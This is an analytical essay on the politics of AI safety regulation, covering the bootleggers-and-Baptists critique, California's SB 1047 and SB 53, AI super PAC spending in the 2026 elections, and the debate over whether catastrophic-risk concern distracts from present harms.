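The economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council in 1976 to review the costs of proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but he recounted in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many already knew quite a bit, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that companies often want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses.

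His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content too, since a simple ban is easy to administer.

The theory depends on the Baptists being sincere, because no legislator could defend a law by saying that it was good for bootleggers. Proof that AI researchers honestly fear extinction therefore doesn't rebut the charge of capture. But the bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

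In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who fear extinction as the Baptists, who sincerely believe regulation is needed, and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers, who stand to profit from it. He argued that regulation would create a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from competition by startups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that had been "too big to fail" are now much larger, but this is weak evidence that they shaped the law in their favor, since they might have grown without it.

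Andreessen also said that anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster "AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. This stretches the theory, because a researcher on a grant gains nothing when a rule shuts out a startup. By the same standard, an investor whose wealth depends on AI companies would be a bootlegger for deregulation, and people who sincerely expect AI to cure diseases could be the Baptists. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist who had worked in government, applies the theory to deregulation too. Andreessen himself conceded that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and that critics should answer both groups' arguments on their merits.

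### Do the rules favour large companies?

If Andreessen is right, we would expect AI safety rules to have high fixed costs, which hurt small companies most. We would also expect established companies to support the rules and to get exemptions from the parts that would hurt them.

Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. A startup with $10 million in annual revenue would lose half of it. A company with $7 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in October 2025, would lose 0.07%. But SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires developers to publish their safety protocols only if their revenue exceeds $500 million, and at that size $5 million is 1% of revenue. A company trying to crush startups would have argued for no threshold. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic supported this exemption and proposed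 an early version of it.

The threshold doesn't fully protect small companies. SB 53 puts some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, although very few startups could afford that much computing. Startups that build their products on a larger company's model would also suffer if the law made that model more expensive or delayed it.

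Exempting small companies can also make a safety rule less effective. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

SB 1047 was the stronger of the two bills. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* counts Anthropic as an opponent, which is a better description of its position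 before the changes.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company was "pleased", and Meta called the law a step in the right direction. The two companies gave up nothing by praising a law that had already been signed. Before the signing, OpenAI had asked California to treat a developer as complying if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Large developers are the ones with such agreements, so this request comes closest to the exemption for incumbents that the theory predicts. OpenAI argued that companies shouldn't have to satisfy several overlapping sets of rules. Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 53 could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies.

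If companies supported regulation because its fixed costs burden smaller rivals, Google should have been the keenest supporter. Its parent company had $350 billion in revenue in 2024 and could have absorbed the cost far more easily than Anthropic, yet Google opposed the stronger bill. A better version of the theory is that a company gains from rules requiring what it already does. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 would cost it little. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies too, so Anthropic's advantage over its main rivals was small.

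### The dispute between Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay comparing AI to "something grown" and saying that its developers do not fully understand it. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for most of a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

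Clark answered that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and had shown it the importance of a federal standard. In a longer statement a few days later, Amodei said that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. That is a good reply about startups that buy Claude, but it doesn't cover startups that want to build a competing model.

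Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic was solely responsible for the states' laws. The company spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. But OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had spent so far in 2025. California's legislators were also considering SB 1047 before Anthropic came to favor it.

The same article says that Sacks's complaint "should ring entirely hollow" because he has interests of his own. His firm, Craft Ventures, had funded a company that makes AI tools for federal contractors, and the company advertised his White House job when it announced the deal. Sacks and the firm said they had sold large parts of their AI investments. His charge could still be true despite those interests.

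Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were worried but called its mission hypocritical. Shapira argued that when a safety company builds AI, it makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. If Albergotti is right, Sacks was wrong to suggest that the fear is a pretence. But a sincere company can still lobby for rules that suit it, and may easily believe that those rules are right.

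### What Anthropic loses and gains

Anthropic has given up some business. Amodei says it is the only leading AI company to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control, and that this costs it significant short-term revenue, though he gives no figure. It refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude, although the Pentagon had awarded it a two-year, $200 million agreement in 2025. It also released a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of cyber defenders instead of selling it to everyone. A company that cared only about sales would have been less likely to make these decisions, so they are some evidence that Anthropic's concern about safety is sincere.

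They are weaker evidence about its policy proposals, because a company can hold itself to a strict standard without asking the government to impose it on others. The clearest harm to the company from supporting regulation has been the hostility of an administration that is also a customer.

Anthropic could gain from its position on AI safety. A reputation for caution may attract business customers and researchers. The restrictions it wants on exporting advanced chips would hold back its Chinese competitors. A general slowdown would help whichever companies were already ahead.

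The company's demands have also grown. When it made its first $20 million donation in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked mainly for transparency rules that would cover only the developers of the most powerful models. By July, Anthropic (2026) was arguing that transparency was no longer enough. It wanted developers of models that pose catastrophic risks to test them, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. It also wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of a dangerous model.

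Complying with these rules would cost far more than publishing a safety protocol. A new company approaching the frontier would have to meet them before it could sell its best model, while Anthropic would already have the staff and procedures. Andreessen's theory fits this proposal much better than it fits SB 53. But the government could also use this power to block Anthropic's next model, and a cynical company would hesitate to offer it to an administration that had spent months attacking the company.

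### Two networks of super PACs

The companies' disagreement moved into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group started in August 2025, wants light federal rules that would override state laws. By the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had each given it $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million. The Brockmans gave personally, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections.

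Public First supports stricter regulation. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Brad Carson set it up with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Anthropic gave its money to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. Both networks have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Meta launched its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation.

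In a report carried by WYSU (2026), the researcher Molly White said that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". It probably does, but the theory predicts that established companies will spend money to support regulation, and only one is doing so. Meta, OpenAI's president and some of OpenAI's investors are spending money to oppose it.

However, Leading the Future also wants some regulation. A mild national law would free large companies from stricter state laws, and companies have long seen the value of a uniform rule. Yandle's oldest example is thirteenth-century London weavers, who got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. Anthropic says it also prefers a national standard, but it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

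### How much money there was

Published figures for the two networks differ because they measure different things.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money the network announced | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

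The $140 million comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Citation Needed, White's publication, counted only $80.8 million in the network's super PACs late in the campaign. The announcement also covered affiliated groups, including Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Some of the money may never have arrived. A syndicated report on the results in NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed", and Brockman, for instance, backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

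Anthropic probably gave 40% or less of Public First's money, though Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its share at half of $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that total on 30 June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. Anthropic gave another $20 million three weeks later, which would have raised the total to at least $100 million.

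The two networks spent about $117 million on the midterms. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million for all AI super PACs, using White's tracker, which covers House and Senate races. The $117 million also includes spending on at least one race for governor, and probably money that the networks passed to other committees or spent on issue advertisements. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections, mostly for reasons unrelated to this dispute.

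### Who the donors were

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its donations to influence any candidate's election. But if Anthropic's donations pay for polling and public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Many of those other donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in spring 2026 that Public First Action had passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it did not name. A few people had given to the super PACs directly and so appeared in federal records, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000. Cohen said that using a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". He's right about Washington, but Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its most important AI issue,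 and voters also have an interest in knowing who pays for its advertisements.

At that time Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed all their donors, so on this point the opponents of regulation were more open than its supporters. But besides Build American AI's secret donors, there were other gaps in the opponents' disclosure. Perplexity, an AI company that cannot legally spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity. In October a new super PAC in the network, Building the Future, began advertising in South Carolina's Senate race. Transformer's tracker shows that it spent $2.5 million there, but the tracker's latest receipts are from 30 September, before the advertisements began, and show no money received.

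### The Alex Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that the network's spokesman described him as a tool of the effective altruism movement. Bores replied that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".

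The network spent about $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a total of about $23 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports $21.3 million from federal records, so the $15 million may include spending that Sledge did not count. On any of these figures, Bores had much more AI money behind him than against him.

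He lost, coming second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore kept out one legislator without replacing him with an opponent of regulation. It may still have frightened other legislators. Sledge compares its methods to those of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules. But the race also led Brockman to cancel his second gift and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, to say he would not give again.

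### Reading the November results

In NDTV Profit's count, Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it spent its money better.

Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 wins out of 48, or 88%, even if its money has no effect. Another group that backs 17 candidates with 50% chances can expect eight or nine wins. These figures are invented but close to the real ones. To measure the money's effect, someone would have to compare each result with a forecast made before the spending began.

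Money spent on a safe seat can still affect who wins it, because the real contest may be the primary. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, and Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The national swing to the Democrats also affected the totals. Leading the Future spent more than $500,000 supporting Aaron Flint in a Montana district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described as reliably Republican, and he lost. Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, also lost. Stan puts the spending in support of her at $4.8 million across two super PACs, while NDTV Profit puts it at more than $4.1 million.

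Donors may gain little even when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First's winning candidates included two architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. But Leading the Future needs fewer allies in Congress than Public First, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

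### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether he was funding or coordinating its critics. One of the nonprofits, Encode AI, had filed a brief in the case supporting Musk's request to stop the restructuring.

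Encode was also campaigning for SB 53. In October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's decision to support Musk in court raised fair questions about who was behind it. The head of another nonprofit, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists and congressional offices he had spoken to about the restructuring.

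A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask who is paying the other side's supporters. Messages about a state safety bill are much less relevant to that question, and a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers even to object to a subpoena. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great. Whatever its motive, OpenAI was putting pressure on supporters of a safety law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big AI companies secretly want such laws.

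### When a rule is both profitable and useful

Yandle's theory fits AI safety in one respect, because people who sincerely fear catastrophe support the same rules as a company with money at stake. At Anthropic, the people who fear catastrophe often have a financial stake themselves. Andreessen goes further and claims that large companies are using the fear to build a cartel. That does not fit the California bills well, since most large developers fought the stronger bill and the law that passed mostly spares small companies. His warning applies better to rules that would let a government block new models, and to a weak federal law written to please the companies that want to avoid state laws.

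A rule may reduce a risk even if a company profits from it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, and historians still argue about how much that influenced its decision. Governments agreed on limits the following year and later tightened them, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

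## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

David Sacks and Marc Andreessen accuse AI safety advocates of wanting too much regulation. Critics on the left, including many AI ethics researchers, complain that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies avoid regulation. They care most about the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and lost work.

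The critics make three claims. One is that fear of a future catastrophe takes attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. Another is that this fear advertises AI, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. The last is that the fear comes with an elitist philosophy descended from eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. A reader can accept one claim and reject the others, and AI could be dangerous even if all three were true.

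### The distraction argument

AlgorithmWatch is a European nonprofit that investigates how automated decisions affect people. Müller and Spielkamp set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but object that longtermists let the number of future people outweigh any injustice to the living. They conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other".

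Müller and Spielkamp are right about strict longtermists. But the case for AI safety can rest on benefits to living people alone, as Shulman and Thornley's calculation showed, and policymakers then have to weigh a safety law against other ways of helping those people. Müller and Spielkamp would still object that cost-benefit analysis leaves out dignity and rights, which they think nobody should trade away for benefits, however large.

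Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that do not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported, though they accepted that some trade-offs may exist. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so he has a stake in the answer.

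### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether headlines about existential risk make people care less about present harms. They showed participants five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across subjects.

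The experiments involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much each would matter. The June experiment repeated measures from the earlier two.

| Rating | Effect of existential-risk headlines, first test | Effect in June |
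|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. The usual 5% standard would be expected to produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect, so they applied a stricter test, which the table also uses. Their best evidence for distraction, a drop of 0.42 points, narrowly missed that test and did not reappear in June. By a rough calculation from their figures, the June result makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

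People who read about extinction became more worried about it, but their worry about everything else barely changed. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

Hoes described the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating her experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured how ordinary people answered a survey after reading a few headlines. A respondent can rate both risks highly, but a senator who spends an hour on superintelligence has one hour less for deepfakes, and a foundation cannot spend the same grant twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of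 Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

Other evidence also suggests that the public is hard to distract. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a poll in which existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. The Seismic Foundation, which employs Trippenbach and Scala, was also behind that poll, so the two sources are not independent.

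### Money, researchers and legislators

Müller and Spielkamp, citing a 2023 LessWrong post, say that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much "oxygen" that takes up.

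These sums show that catastrophe campaigners are well funded. To show that they took money away from work on present harms, a critic would have to know what the donors would have funded otherwise. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also fund global health and pandemic prevention, so if they had never heard of AI risk, the money might well have gone there rather than to research on biased hiring software. Other donors have pledged money for work on present harms. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme that covers AI's effects on work, education and democracy, among other things.

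Concern about catastrophe more plausibly diverts researchers' time. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told Hendrix that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research it favoured. Some of the professors regarded the money as just another grant. A professor who spends that semester on superintelligence cannot spend it on facial recognition, but without the money she might have worked on something unrelated to either. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers moved from studying present harms to studying catastrophe.

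Müller and Spielkamp also looked at the jobs Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising on one day in August 2025 and found fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society than on speculative dangers. The advertisements show which research jobs the companies were trying to fill, but not how many people already did each kind of work.

The legislative record mostly counts against the distraction argument. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The European Union's AI Act regulates both hiring software and the most powerful general models. Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches for AI ethics stayed steady or rose as worry about extinction grew, although they rely on an analysis from 2023.

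British policy gives the critics better evidence. In 2023 the government held a summit that emphasised existential risk, and it also set up an AI Safety Institute. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords soon warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. In February 2025 the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, not on bias or free speech. This directed a limited staff towards some harms and away from others. But ministers chose national security, which includes fraud and child abuse images as well as catastrophe, so fear of extinction can explain only part of the decision.

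### Does fear sell AI?

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as warnings about extinction became common. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT caused both, by impressing investors and alarming other people. They say there is no evidence that the warnings caused the investment.

The history of the AI companies gives the critics more support. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned of disaster, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on AI safety and now criticises it, told Hendrix that DeepMind's founders were also acting on the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or ruin. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, has compared the situation to people terrified of climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

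Some of the people who took the early warnings most seriously decided to build the technology, and their companies then competed to build it faster. This is a worse problem for advocates than the complaint about advertising. A warning can backfire like this and still be correct, but the number of people alarmed can be a misleading measure of advocates' success, since some of those people went on to speed up the technology's development.

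Müller and Spielkamp argue that extinction is a convenient worry for companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. Either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. This is a reasonable suspicion about a chief executive who speaks vaguely of humanity's future, but it doesn't fit specific safety rules, which cost money now. OpenAI, Google and Meta, for example, all opposed SB 1047.

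### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024 Torres and Timnit Gebru published a paper in the journal First Monday about the beliefs behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any mental task. They called these beliefs TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Extropians want people to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and cosmists want much the same. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other three movements are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

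*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument, which starts with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. Twentieth-century eugenicists such as the biologist Julian Huxley developed transhumanism, and they trace the other six movements back to it. They say the seven share members, a belief that technology will bring paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the early eugenicists. They add that billionaires attracted to these ideas have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements, and that this money has driven much of the research on AGI.

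The paper also contains an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against its intended use. If a system is meant to do any task, nobody can list everything it should and should not do, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. Gebru and Torres conclude that attempting to build AGI is inherently unsafe and that developers should build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they accuse the movement of using the language of safety to escape responsibility for harming marginalised groups.

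Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label identifies something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, including that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan objects to treating everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. The essay appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism.

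James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, also criticise the attack on TESCREAL from the left, in an essay that links it to conspiracy theories. They presented their own left-wing futurism in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). The comparison to conspiracy theories is unfair to Gebru and Torres, since the overlaps between the TESCREAL movements are real and mostly public. Bostrom, for example, co-founded a transhumanist association, helped develop longtermism and wrote the best-known book on superintelligence. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he sent in the 1990s. Readers have good reason to ask what such people would do with power.

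None of this is evidence about whether a model can escape its developer's control, and arguing otherwise would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin. Researchers who test lending programs for racial bias rely on the statistical idea of correlation, even though Galton introduced it.

People can still learn something about a philosophy's values from its history. Someone who hopes digital minds will replace human beings may not count this as a catastrophe, even if most people don't want it. Voters could reasonably ask any advocate or head of an AI company which future they are trying to protect.

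A 2026 essay in The New Republic argues that strict effective altruist reasoning encourages deference to a chosen elite and excuses the concentration of wealth. Its example is a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. A strict effective altruist would call the charity a waste, because the same money spent on mosquito nets might save as many as eight children. The essay grants that many effective altruists are humbler and fund worthy projects.

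The essay also attributes to Bankman-Fried the idea of buying the island nation of Nauru as a bunker from which effective altruists could repopulate the world, and it calls the scheme "eugenic". The lawsuit that revealed the scheme attributed it to a memo between his brother and an official at his foundation. According to the lawsuit, the memo also mentioned human genetic enhancement, so "eugenic" has some basis for the people involved. The word doesn't describe Geoffrey Hinton or Steve Bannon well, since they fear AI for other reasons, and the essay's other examples are mainly about charity.

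Gebru and Torres agree with the catastrophe campaigners more than their tone suggests. Both sides say that companies are building systems they cannot adequately test. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which Yudkowsky also supports. Brennan thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who doesn't.

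### What the two camps want

Some policies serve both camps because present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes this case in general terms. Müller and Spielkamp suggest, for example, that human rights violations could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against larger threats. The two camps also often want the same legal powers for different purposes.

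| Proposal | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe | Where the camps compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Find discrimination in hiring or lending | Find dangerous abilities | What auditors spend their time on |
| Incident reporting | Record fraud, wrongful decisions and harm to children | Record escapes and attempted misuse | Which incidents companies must report |
| Liability | Compensate victims | Give developers a reason to take precautions | Little, though it works less well for catastrophe |
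| Whistleblower protection | Expose lawbreaking | Expose hidden dangers | Little, if the law covers both |
| Limits on data centres | Protect water, electricity bills and quiet | Slow AI down, if the limits apply nearly everywhere | Which demand gets the political effort |

An audit law could give inspectors access to a company's systems without specifying what they must look for. But testing a hiring program requires data on real applicants, while testing whether a model can help make biological weapons requires biologists and a secure laboratory. Campaigners focused on present harms usually want the results published, but those focused on catastrophe may want some kept secret, since a report on how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help others do the same.

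California's 2025 law SB 53 shows how definitions can favour one camp. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a program that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants would not count. Its whistleblower protection covers employees who warn of catastrophic risk, while someone who discovers illegal discrimination has to rely on older laws. Legislators could widen both definitions without weakening the protection against catastrophe.

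Legal liability works better for present harms than for catastrophes. Someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm can sue, and the company can pay. But if a developer worth $10 billion caused a disaster that killed 10,000 people, the damage would be $130 billion at $13 million a life, and the owners could lose only the $10 billion they have in the company. They would therefore bear only about a thirteenth of the damage, which is why catastrophe campaigners also want rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

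The camps conflict more directly over how companies build and release models. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which may greatly reduce present harms but do nothing to control a superintelligent system. Many researchers who study bias want developers to publish their models so that outsiders can examine them. But once a model is public, nobody can take it back from someone who wants to use it to make a weapon.

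### Joint campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which both work on catastrophic risk, sponsored SB 53 jointly with Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The law combined safety rules for large developers with plans for a public computing cluster, meant to make universities and others less dependent on big technology companies.

The two camps were also on the same side in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI. Child-safety groups and unions opposed the ban, as did Encode. They were defending different laws, but the ban threatened nearly all of those laws.

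In February 2026 Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of billionaires, visited Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares at their offices in Berkeley. The next month Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, with signs including "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER".

Alex McCoy, who was organising the left for Humans First, told Transformer that larger protests would have to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks these problems all arise because a small group of investors and executives has too much power. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that in such an alliance AI safety will become an "omnicause", and that legislators will satisfy protesters with data centre limits and drop the rules on catastrophe. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate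 anyway, and that campaigners who stay out of politics will get nothing. Humans First tested his approach only briefly, because it became a conservative organisation in April.

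## Where do advocates' other commitments conflict with safety goals?

Allies, a party, an employer or a country can pull an advocate away from rules on catastrophic AI risks. Anton Leicht feared that allies could do this. A commitment to any of them conflicts with safety goals only when it makes the advocate do less for safety than someone with the same beliefs about AI but no such commitment.

Advocates' other commitments can conflict with safety goals in three ways. A commitment can change which risks an advocate sees, so that someone who works closely with the American military thinks hard about how China would use a powerful model but very little about how the Pentagon would. It can make an advocate refuse a useful compromise, as when a campaigner opposes an audit law because it contains a clause her allies hate. It can also lead an advocate to do things that raise the risk, such as building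 a dangerous technology to have a say over it.

### Founding AI companies in order to steer them

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) points out that safety advocates helped found three leading AI companies. They expected someone to build very powerful AI whatever they did, and wanted it to be someone who understood the danger. The Economist's editorial in Hindustan Times says that effective altruists now control the technology's development "to a degree", but have probably sped it up by creating more companies and so more competition.

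The founders can point to real influence. People inside a company can test a new model before outsiders see it and argue against releasing it. California later required large developers to publish safety policies like the one Anthropic already had. If cautious people had all stayed in universities, less cautious people would probably have built much the same systems, perhaps a few years later.

The same reasoning justifies one company after another. OpenAI's founders did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, to control the technology alone. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed about safety. Each new company hired researchers, raised money and gave the others a reason to hurry.

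Invented numbers can illustrate the founders' bet. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 20% without them, and their careful company has a one in three chance of building the decisive system. If its precautions would then halve the risk, founding it lowers the overall risk by a sixth, before counting any extra haste it causes. The founders break even if that haste raises the underlying risk from 20% to 24%, and do harm if it raises it further. If their company has only a one in ten chance of getting there first, an increase of about one percentage point is enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody knows the real figures, but founders have an obvious temptation to overestimate the chance that their own company will build the decisive system.

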